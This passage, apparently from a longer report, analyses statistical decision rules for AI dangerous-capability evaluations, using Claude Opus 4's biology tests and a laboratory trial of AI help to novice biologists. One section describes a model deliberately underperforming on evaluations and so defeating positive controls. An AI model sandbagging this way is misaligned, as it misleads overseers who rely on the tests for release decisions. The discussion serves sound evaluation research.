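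A rule can specify in advance the unit for counting errors. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, requires a one-sided 95% upper bound of at most 20% on one type of error and counts that error by distinct physical component. It also allows a verdict of "not estimable", in addition to pass and fail, for its structural hypotheses, which keeps testers from treating missing evidence as a good result.

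### Comparing a new model with an old one

Sometimes nobody can defend a particular p₀, but an older model has been on sale for a year without trouble. The developer may then want to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. A non-significant difference between the two can't show that, although medical researchers have often argued as if it could. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a non-significant test for a difference.

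No finite sample can prove that two models are exactly equal, as Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain for drugs. Researchers therefore choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If d is the new model's success rate minus the old one's, there are two possible claims:

- Equivalence means that d lies between −Δ and Δ. Analysts have to reject both "d is −Δ or lower" and "d is Δ or higher", usually with two one-sided tests at 5% each. This amounts to requiring the whole 90% interval for d to lie within the margin.
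- Non-inferiority means that the new model isn't worse by Δ or more. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means more capable, so analysts only have to reject "d is Δ or higher".

Non-inferiority is usually the relevant claim, since it is not a safety concern if a new model is worse at hacking. But a sharp fall in the score may mean that the test broke or that the model deliberately underperformed, so the lower limit is still a useful check.

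Suppose both models attempt the same 400 hacking tasks. The old model solves 40 and the new one 48. They both solve the same 18, the new model alone solves 30, and the old one alone solves 22. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its paired standard error is

√(30 + 22 − 8²/400) / 400 = 1.8 points

With a margin of 5 points, the observed difference of 2 points is 7 points above the lower limit, or 3.9 standard errors (p ≈ 0.00005), and 3 points below the upper limit, or 1.67 standard errors (p ≈ 0.048). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the developer can claim equivalence. The 90% interval, from −0.96 to 4.96 points, lies within the margin.

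The new model passes narrowly, and a stricter convention would reverse the result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tests equivalence at 5% on each side but non-inferiority at 2.5%, which uses the upper end of the 95% interval. Here that upper end is 5.5 points, so the new model would count as equivalent to the old one but not as non-inferior. To avoid this contradiction, a rule should use one error rate for both claims. The European Medicines Agency has argued for 95% intervals throughout, according to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025).

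*NOLLI* (2026) compares 12 models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 points to decide whether the scores are equivalent. All 12 models meet this standard, although four show statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

### Choosing the margin

The result of the worked example depends on the 5-point margin. With the 2-point margin that Gringras used, the new model would have been far from passing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known level of noise, instead of picking a round number.

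Drug regulators have a more definite method. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers first make a cautious estimate of how much better the old drug is than a placebo. The new drug must then keep a share of that benefit, typically at least half. If the estimate is 5 points and the new drug must keep half, the margin is 2.5 points, meaning the new drug can be at most that much worse than the old one.

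A developer could copy this by setting the margin at half the distance between the old model's score and a danger threshold. If the old model scored 10% and the threshold were 20%, the margin would be 5 points. A more cautious developer would measure the distance from the upper end of the old model's 95% interval, about 13%. The margin would then be little more than 3 points, and the new model would fail. But a developer that trusts its threshold hardly needs the comparison, because it can test the new model against the threshold directly. Here the new model would pass, because its upper bound of about 15% is below 20%.

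Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, doubt that anyone can usually justify a margin objectively. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support, which in the example is about 5 points at 95% confidence, and letting decision-makers weigh the losses themselves. As critics point out, a margin computed from the data passes its own test by construction, but the bound is no less informative for that, and a developer can publish it next to the verdict under the prespecified margin. The developer shouldn't see the bound first and then claim that 5 points was always acceptable. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the results were in, and the paper labelled the resulting equivalence test exploratory.

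Axelsson warns of two further problems with these comparisons. The first is that small losses add up if each new treatment only has to come close to the last one. Anthropic calls the same problem "frog-boiling". Developers can limit it by comparing several generations of models to the same old model. The second problem is that a badly run trial makes treatments look alike. In AI evaluations, poor elicitation benefits a developer that hopes to find no difference, because two models that both fail most tasks will have similar scores.

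Equivalence on one outcome also doesn't establish equivalence on another. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six small language models. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

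### What a larger sample can't repair

A confidence bound on the success rate applies only to the conditions of the test, and attackers may find conditions under which the model performs better. In an example from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw in one benchmark. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Testing ten times as many tasks with the original setup would have made the 5% estimate more precise but would not have revealed these higher rates.

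Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. For misuse by people, though, they accept that testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It is therefore easier to justify concluding that amateurs couldn't get dangerous work out of a model than that a state couldn't, and the decision rule should specify which attackers it covers.

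A positive control shows whether the testers' methods work on at least one capable model. Clymer and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* (2024) that developers also need a large safety margin, since they can't easily rule out later gains from scaffolding. The UK's AI Security Institute holds that confidence in arguments that a capability is absent should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold. By that standard, zero successes on much easier tasks is better evidence than a bound just below p₀ on the hard ones.

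A test can also miss a dangerous capability if its tasks are unrepresentative. Zero harmful answers on one set of prompts puts no mathematical limit on the harm from a different set. Kaur found that the prompts in two safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real questions from ordinary users, though this doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. For some threats, nobody can run the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that testers can't watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon and have to use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions.

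Testers can partly avoid this problem by testing the model on easier parts of the dangerous task, one of the options in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. A model that can't find the weak server in a small simulated network probably can't find one in a large company's network. The argument fails if an attacker can skip that step, for instance by buying a stolen password.

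Deliberate underperformance weakens the statistical evidence even more. If a model fails all 2,995 attempts on purpose, the failures result from a single decision and provide about as much evidence as one failure. In that case a positive control can mislead, because the reference model may have been trying to succeed while the tested model was not. Some researchers propose fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to reveal what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply the solutions, but not for kinds of attack that the model has discovered and no human knows.

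## Ranking several outcomes so that one decides

Most of the rules so far apply to a single number. A real hacking test also yields completion times, partial scores, expert opinions and results on separate skills, which rarely all agree. Suppose the invented model, which solved 12 of 40 tasks, worked faster than last year's model, but three of five experts thought its methods crude. Someone who wants to release it can emphasise the experts' view, while someone worried about it can point to the speed. OpenAI and Marcus could disagree about GPT-4 partly because OpenAI hadn't said which of its five measures would decide.

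### What each rank may support

Drug researchers avoid this problem by ranking their outcomes before a trial begins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the ranks in two guidelines, *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 1998) and *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022).

| Rank | What it may support |
|---|---|
| Primary | The main conclusion of the trial |
| Secondary | A further claim, but only after success on the primary outcome |
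| Exploratory | A question for a later trial |

A trial should generally have only one primary outcome, the one that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main question. Researchers also use it to choose the sample size. Secondary outcomes should be few, because the analysis corrects for their number, so each additional one makes it harder to show an effect on any of them. Exploratory outcomes need no correction, since nobody bases a conclusion on them. Under FDA's 1998 guideline, redefining the primary outcome after researchers know who received which treatment is almost always unacceptable.

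The most important outcome isn't always the primary one. In some cancer trials, researchers make survival a secondary outcome and use the time until the disease gets worse as the primary one, because they can detect an effect on it sooner and more easily. For a similar reason, an AI developer may choose an easier step, such as finding the weak server in a network, as its primary outcome. This suits a rule-out better than a rule-in, because a model that finds the server may still fail at the later steps.

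These restrictions exist to prevent false claims that a drug works. FDA's 2022 guideline doesn't cover unplanned safety analyses, and researchers who see unexpected liver failures shouldn't ignore them just because liver failure wasn't a listed outcome. The same asymmetry makes sense for AI. If the primary outcome doesn't rule out a capability, no secondary outcome should clear the model. But if the primary outcome clears the model and an exploratory result looks dangerous, the developer should run a new test of that result, with its own decision rule, before release. Otherwise the developer could ignore an unwelcome result by calling it exploratory.

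### Four corrections applied to the same results

Ranking matters because every extra outcome that can decide is another chance of error. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that has none of the capabilities, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The figure is lower when the tests tend to err together, but it usually stays well above 5%, the figure for one primary outcome.

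Sometimes a developer needs several outcomes that can each support a claim. It then has to keep the chance of any false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, at 5% for the whole group. Suppose it tests four hacking skills, and the null hypothesis for each is that the model is no better than the threshold:

| | Skill | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Breaking into a network | 0.010 |
| B | Finding unknown flaws | 0.030 |
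| C | Avoiding detection | 0.060 |
| D | Exploiting known flaws | 0.015 |

Without a correction, the developer would declare A, B and D present.

Under the **Bonferroni** method, the limit for each of the four p-values is 0.0125, and only A passes. The method works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Under **Holm's method**, the developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A passes (0.010 against 0.0125) and so does D (0.015 against 0.0167). B fails (0.030 against 0.025), so the developer stops before testing C. Holm's method is valid wherever Bonferroni's is and never passes fewer outcomes. The limit can rise after each pass because, if that pass was correct, one fewer test remains that could raise a false alarm.

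(A variant by Hochberg uses the same limits but starts from the largest p-value. Here it gives the same verdicts as Holm's. If all four p-values were 0.04, it would declare all four skills present and Holm's would declare none. But its guarantee can fail when tests tend to err in opposite directions.)

In a fixed-sequence procedure, the developer ranks the skills beforehand and tests each in order at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. If the order is A, B, C, D, then A and B pass and C fails, so the developer can't claim D, even though D's p-value is half of B's. If the developer had put C first, it could have claimed nothing.

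In **gatekeeping**, the developer sorts the skills into groups and tests the second group only if the first succeeds. Suppose A and B are primary and must both pass, while C and D are secondary. A and B both pass at 5%, so the developer tests C and D with Holm's method. D passes because its p-value of 0.015 is below 0.025, and C fails. In a "parallel" version, one success in the first group is enough to test the second, but A and B have to share the 5%. A passes at 0.025 and B doesn't. Only A's half of the 5% carries over to the second group, so D fails because its p-value would have to be below 0.0125.

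| Method | Skills declared present |
|---|---|
| No correction | A, B, D |
| Bonferroni | A |
| Holm | A, D |
| Fixed sequence (A, B, C, D) | A, B |
| Gatekeeping, both primaries required | A, B, D |
| Gatekeeping, one primary required | A |

Each corrected method keeps false alarms at 5% if the developer chooses it in advance. A developer that chooses the method after seeing the results can decide whether the model counts as able to find unknown flaws, perhaps the most worrying skill on the list.

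*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what the user asked for, gives a real example of verdicts that depend on the correction method. It includes 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Three of the six correlations between its Recovery measure and existing benchmarks were significant without a correction, and none was under Holm's method. All three remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those claimed, not the chance of any false finding. That may suit a search for leads, where a few errors are tolerable, but it suits a release decision less well because a single false finding can settle the decision.

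A correction also depends on which tests it covers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) highlights eight comparisons between safety filters, seven of which remain significant under Holm's method. But the researchers acknowledge that they fixed the group of eight after the results were available. If someone picks the eight most striking comparisons out of a hundred, dividing the significance threshold by eight is far too lenient.

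### Clearing a model of ten capabilities

As with the zero-success rule, a developer needs no correction if it clears a model only when all of, say, ten tests rule their capability out. Suppose the model actually has the seventh capability. Then

P(cleared) = P(all ten tests clear it) ≤ P(test 7 clears it) ≤ 0.05

The other nine tests can only make a false clearance rarer, whether or not the tests are independent. Statisticians call a rule that requires a pass on every test an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proposed it for factory products that have to meet several standards. It exactly fixes the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad product, which corresponds to false clearance here. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) explains how the same logic allows a test of equivalence to use 5% on each side.

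The 5% is the worst case, for a model that is at the threshold on one capability and far below it on the other nine. If the tests are independent, a model at the threshold on two capabilities passes at most 0.25% of the time.

The price is that harmless models often fail. If each test has a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model, and the tests are independent, all ten clear it with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

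The true figure is probably higher, because a model that is weak at one kind of hacking is usually weak at others, but it can't exceed 90%. To clear a harmless model 90% of the time with independent tests, the developer would need about 99% power on each test, which would require samples roughly 80% larger.

Drug trials lose power in the same way. With two required outcomes and 80% power on each, a trial of an effective drug succeeds only 64% of the time. Some researchers have suggested compensating by testing each outcome at a 6% or 7% significance level. The FDA considers that unacceptable because it weakens the evidence on each outcome, and each one is essential. The same objection applies to AI, since a model with one dangerous capability could then pass 7% of the time.

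A developer could instead test for presence and flag the model if any of the ten tests is significant at 5%. This rule flags a harmless model 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). It also treats inconclusive tests differently from the rule "clear only if all ten tests clear it". An inconclusive test holds the model back under that rule but lets it through under "flag if any test flags it".

The differences are large. This table assumes independent tests that each have 90% power, at the 5% level, to reach the correct conclusion:

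| Rule | Harmless model held back | Model with one of the ten capabilities cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only if all ten are ruled out | 65% | 2% |
| Flag if any of ten is significant | 40% | 6% |
| The same, with Bonferroni (0.5% each) | 5% | 35% |
| Flag if at least two are significant | 9% | 66% |
| Flag only if all ten are significant | about 0% | about 100% |

With Bonferroni, the developer gets far fewer false alarms but clears almost six times as many of the dangerous models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how common dangerous models are. Requiring two significant results makes sense if all ten tests measure the same capability, because a model that has it should show it on more than one test. If the tests measure ten different dangers, the developer would miss most models that have only one.

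Some decisions combine the two kinds of rule. A developer replacing a safety filter might require fewer harmful answers on at least one topic and no meaningful increase on any other. *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for drugs that must be better on one outcome and not worse on the rest. The method calculates a single adjusted significance level for all the tests to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

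### Two rules for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used both kinds of rule in its biology tests of Claude Opus 4. One test used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The four parts covered interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning gene cloning. Anthropic counted the threshold as reached only if a model matched or beat humans on all four. Opus 4 did so on three but scored well below humans on figures, so it didn't reach the threshold.

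Here, an all-of rule makes false clearance more likely, because it raises an alarm only if the model scores at or above the human level on all four parts. A model exactly as good as the humans on every part would do so about half the time on each. If the results are independent, it would reach the threshold only about 6% of the time, and adding a fifth part would halve that figure.

The rule would make sense if an attacker needed the model for all four skills. But a person can interpret a figure, or find someone who can, while using the model for the other three. Weakness at interpreting figures is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't help. Anthropic also ran this test without search or bioinformatics tools, which may have lowered the scores. The rule probably did little harm, since this was only one of several biology tests and Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards anyway.

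The other test, by SecureBio, measured whether a model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. It covered ten pathogens, and the threshold was full success on at least one. No model reached it. Every model produced some designs that met one of the two requirements, but no design met both.

Across the ten pathogens, this is an any-of rule, so it errs towards false alarms. That fits the threat, because an attacker needs only one pathogen. For each pathogen, it is an all-of rule, which also fits, because an order that gets past the checks is useless if the fragments don't assemble. If Anthropic had counted either requirement alone, every model would have reached the threshold. The main risk of a false alarm comes from marking errors, since a design that works is evidence of the capability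 even if the model rarely produces one. If the markers had a 5% chance of wrongly passing a design for each pathogen, they would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. They can reduce that rate by having a second expert check any apparent success.

For a third group of tests, on automating AI research, Anthropic specified neither rule. Opus 4 exceeded the threshold on some tasks, including two versions of a code-optimisation problem and, in its best run, a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic still concluded that the model didn't pose the autonomy risks it was testing for, because performance was well below the thresholds on "most evaluations" and its researchers agreed that the model couldn't replace an entry-level colleague. The conclusion looks right for Opus 4. But under FDA's 1998 guideline, researchers with several primary outcomes should state whether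 success requires any of them, some minimum number or all. Anthropic's overview of these tests gives no minimum, so it is unclear how many thresholds Opus 4 would have had to exceed to change the conclusion.

Anthropic's decision-makers also had the scores of every snapshot of Opus 4. Using only the best snapshot's score on each test would be another any-of rule. If six snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. This makes false clearance less likely, but it also makes a threshold based on single-snapshot scores stricter than it looks.

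### What a composite score can hide

A developer can avoid both the correction and the choice between "any" and "all" by combining several outcomes into one. Drug researchers often do this when serious events are rare. In the RENAAL kidney-disease trial, researchers counted whichever of three events happened first to each patient. Of these first events, 52% were a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of failing kidneys), 19% were end-stage kidney disease and 29% were deaths.

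A single test of the combined outcome needs no correction for multiple testing. But FDA warns that a drug may look good because it improves the least important component, and may even worsen a more important one. FDA therefore expects researchers to examine and report each component.

Averages of AI test scores have the same problem. Suppose a developer averages five hacking skills and sets a threshold of 50%:

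| | Planning | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Moving through the network | Hiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 95% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| Model Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 64% |

Model Y exceeds the threshold and model X doesn't. If the concern is skilled criminals who need help only with finding new flaws to exploit, X is the more dangerous model, and the rule should use the score for finding flaws. If the concern is beginners who need help with every step, Y can't get them through the network and both models may be fairly safe. The rule should then use the lowest of the five scores or, better, the share of complete attacks that succeed.

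Separate averages can't show how often a model completes both steps in the same run. If it completes each step in half of its runs, it may complete both in anywhere from none to half of them. The DNA test avoided this problem by requiring both successes in the same design. FDA describes a similar outcome for diabetes, where a patient counts as a success only if they have normal long-term blood sugar and no episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

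Composite scores are less well supported for safety behaviour than for ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability tended to rank models similarly, but those meant to measure the same safety concept did not do so consistently. The safety benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, because a concept may have several distinct parts, but averaging them can combine unrelated things under one name. This may partly explain why Gringras found the reliability of a combined safety score so uncertain.

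### Many models on one test

Developers are also more likely to find a false difference when they compare many models. Four models make six pairs, and six independent tests at 5% would give a 26% chance of at least one false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The rate was below 26% because the pairs overlap, and a Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%.

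Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 general-knowledge questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without a correction for multiple comparisons, and three with Bonferroni's or Holm's method. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

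Šidák's correction is slightly looser, setting the limit for k independent tests at 1 − 0.95^(1/k). For 15 tests that is 0.00341, so the verdict on this pair would depend on how the p-value was rounded. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák's method for confidence intervals in small samples. A developer that hasn't named its correction in advance could probably justify either verdict.

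Mandujano Reyes recommends first running one "omnibus" test of whether all the models are equal, and comparing pairs only if they aren't. This suits a public ranking, but a release decision rarely requires comparing every pair. A developer with one new model and five older ones can compare the new model with each of the others, which takes five tests instead of 15 and raises the Bonferroni limit from 0.33% to 1%. If it only wants to know whether the new model is more capable than its predecessor, it needs one test and no correction.

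Suppose instead that the developer wants to release a model because it is no more dangerous than those already on sale. If the model must be shown non-inferior to all five rivals, the developer can test each comparison at the 5% level. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) uses this approach to compare one treatment with the best of several others. But developers usually argue that some rival is already just as capable, which requires non-inferiority to only one of them. With five chances to pass, the false clearance rate could be as high as 25%. The developer should therefore test each comparison at 1%, or name the rival before testing.

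## A laboratory trial with a prespecified main outcome

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They chose one primary outcome beforehand, which mattered because most of their other results pointed in the opposite direction from it.

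### The plan

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, recruited 153 people from around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The AI group could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

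Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques. They had five tasks, modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence but using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were practising pipetting and measuring RNA.

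The primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Success on each task after the pipetting exercise was a secondary outcome, and the time taken to succeed was exploratory. The main analysis kept all participants in their assigned groups, even if they dropped out, following the "treatment policy" strategy from drug trials.

Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the analysts and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together. The team registered the trial before participants started. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group.

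### What each result can support

Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759, which is above 0.5 because the AI group had the lower completion rate.

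Because this result is the primary outcome, it determines the trial's main conclusion, which is that the trial didn't show uplift in completing the whole sequence but didn't rule it out either. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures, but the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase, so it supports their conclusion only if an increase of that size isn't substantial.

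The secondary result for growing cells was more favourable to AI:

| Who counts | Internet group | AI group | Risk ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Those who kept to the protocol | 40 of 64 (63%) | 51 of 64 (80%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Participants generally had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions to count as keeping to the protocol. Restricting the analysis to them, known as a per-protocol analysis, seems closer to the threat, since a determined attacker wouldn't give up after two weeks. But it loses part of the protection of randomisation, because people attend or drop out after the groups are formed, and their group may affect which they do. If the AI group's weakest members had left in frustration while the internet group's had stayed, the AI group would look better even if the models were useless. There is no clear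 sign that this happened. The analysis excluded 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, including two from each group who had succeeded at growing cells, though similar numbers don't prove that similar people left.

Hong and colleagues had specified the per-protocol analysis only as support for the analysis of everyone, so it can't replace the p-value of 0.059. They also didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes. They argue that each task reflects a distinct skill, but four independent tests at 5% still have a 19% chance of at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither p-value would meet it. Under the FDA's rules for drugs, a trial that failed on its primary outcome couldn't support a claim based on any secondary one. The result for growing cells is a good reason to test that skill again, but it doesn't justify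 Hong and colleagues' statement that access to AI "did improve" it.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The primary outcome's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) This estimate applies to a single task. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The model's estimate for the core tasks is lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

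Because the researchers built and selected this model after the fact, its estimates are exploratory. They are useful for planning another trial or updating a rough belief. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for the public, gives the range "0.69x to 2.4x" directly after the primary result, without mentioning that it comes from this model. Readers could easily mistake this range for the primary outcome's interval, which is much wider.

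The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). The 21 step results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at each step and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. These results are exploratory too. They suggest that models help beginners get started, and that a later trial could use the furthest step reached as its primary outcome.

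### Why the trial had so little power

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. They were almost right about how many people in the internet group would succeed at growing cells (they assumed 53%, and 55% did). But they assumed that 58.5% of that group would succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. These errors compounded because the primary outcome required success on all three tasks.

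Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which is a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The trial would therefore have missed a near doubling almost two times out of three. They would have needed about 430 people in each group to detect it with 90% power.

Other people's guesses were also too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. A larger pilot study would probably have been more useful than additional expert opinion.

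### Changes made before unblinding

The team changed several criteria after the trial began. On the second day, when few people had passed the pipetting test, it introduced an easier standard that let participants move on to other tasks. Before anyone submitted a DNA sample, it lowered the yield needed for an intermediate milestone because the kits couldn't produce the original amount. After the trial ended, it cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original amount, which even staff results had fallen short of and which participants had been given too little material to reach.

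This last change affected the primary outcome. If the analysts had already known who was in which group, they could have calculated the result under both thresholds and chosen the threshold that gave the result they preferred. Blinded analysts could see how many people passed in total, but not which group a lower threshold would favour.

In this case the change can't have altered the main verdict. The original threshold was stricter, so applying it could only have removed successes. Even if it had removed all five from the internet group and none of the four from the AI group, the p-value would have been about 0.06.

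Changing the statistical test had more effect. The registration specified a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when very few people succeed. The analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation. For growing cells, where 95 people succeeded, the ordinary z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042 and Fisher's test gives 0.059, so the change made a significant secondary result non-significant. (A common correction to the z-test would also have given about 0.059.) If the team had switched after unblinding, critics could reasonably have suspected it of hiding evidence of uplift, particularly since the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial.

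### Three rules applied to the same data

Hong and colleagues had a rule for deciding whether the trial showed uplift, but they report no rule, set in advance, for what a developer or government should do in response. In the METR post, one of the trial's co-authors recommends that companies work out which results should trigger safeguards, and develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

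The forecasts were the closest thing to a prior commitment. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. After the real results came out, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasts show how much such a trial would change people's beliefs, but a developer would still have to decide what level of risk calls for action.

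Suppose three developers had each adopted a different rule before the trial:

| Rule | Result it uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards only if uplift on the primary outcome is significant | P = 0.759 | No new safeguards |
| Go without new safeguards only if the primary outcome rules out a doubling | Upper bound of 2.62 | Grey zone: add safeguards for now and run a larger trial |
| Add safeguards if uplift on any core task is significant among those who kept to the protocol | P = 0.025 for growing cells | Add safeguards |

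All three developers would be following their rules honestly, using figures from the same paper.

The rule that requires significant uplift is the least suitable for safety, because low statistical power makes release more likely. The rule that reacts to any core task is more cautious, but it would raise a false alarm up to 14% of the time if the tests were independent. With a correction for three tasks, the significance threshold would be 0.017 and the result wouldn't have triggered the rule. The rule that requires ruling out a doubling is the best of the three, because a trial that is too small then leads to more testing instead of a clearance.

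That rule also needs to specify the interval method, because the choice can change the result. Hong and colleagues used a method designed for small counts, which gave an upper bound of 2.62. If the developer had used the 2.8-fold level from Anthropic's planning trial instead of a doubling, the result would have been a narrow rule-out. With the same threshold, a common approximation based on logarithms gives an upper bound of 2.83, which would leave the result in the grey zone.

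### Models and baselines that keep changing

A rule also has to specify which models the result covers. The AI group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about six weeks into the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, and its result isn't enough to pass or fail any single one.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running one. (Hong and one coauthor on the laboratory trial also worked on the interview study.) One researcher described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Comparing results from before and after such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges". Paskov and colleagues point out that if everyone in the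 AI group gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but it no longer measures the effect of one fixed model. If only some people get the update, the comparison may be less fair. One possible solution they describe is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

The appropriate control group also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still admitted to using AI at least once, though excluding them changed no conclusion. An internet without AI is a good baseline for measuring how much AI adds in total, but a developer deciding whether to release another model may care more about what that model adds to those already on sale. Always using the latest models as the baseline, however, leads to the "frog-boiling"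 that Anthropic and one interviewee warned about. A rule could require both comparisons.

Interviewees also warned against reading too much into a negative result. One said that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. Another distinction was between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it after a few years' practice. Hong and colleagues tested current use, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. The researchers accept that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

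### What newer models might change

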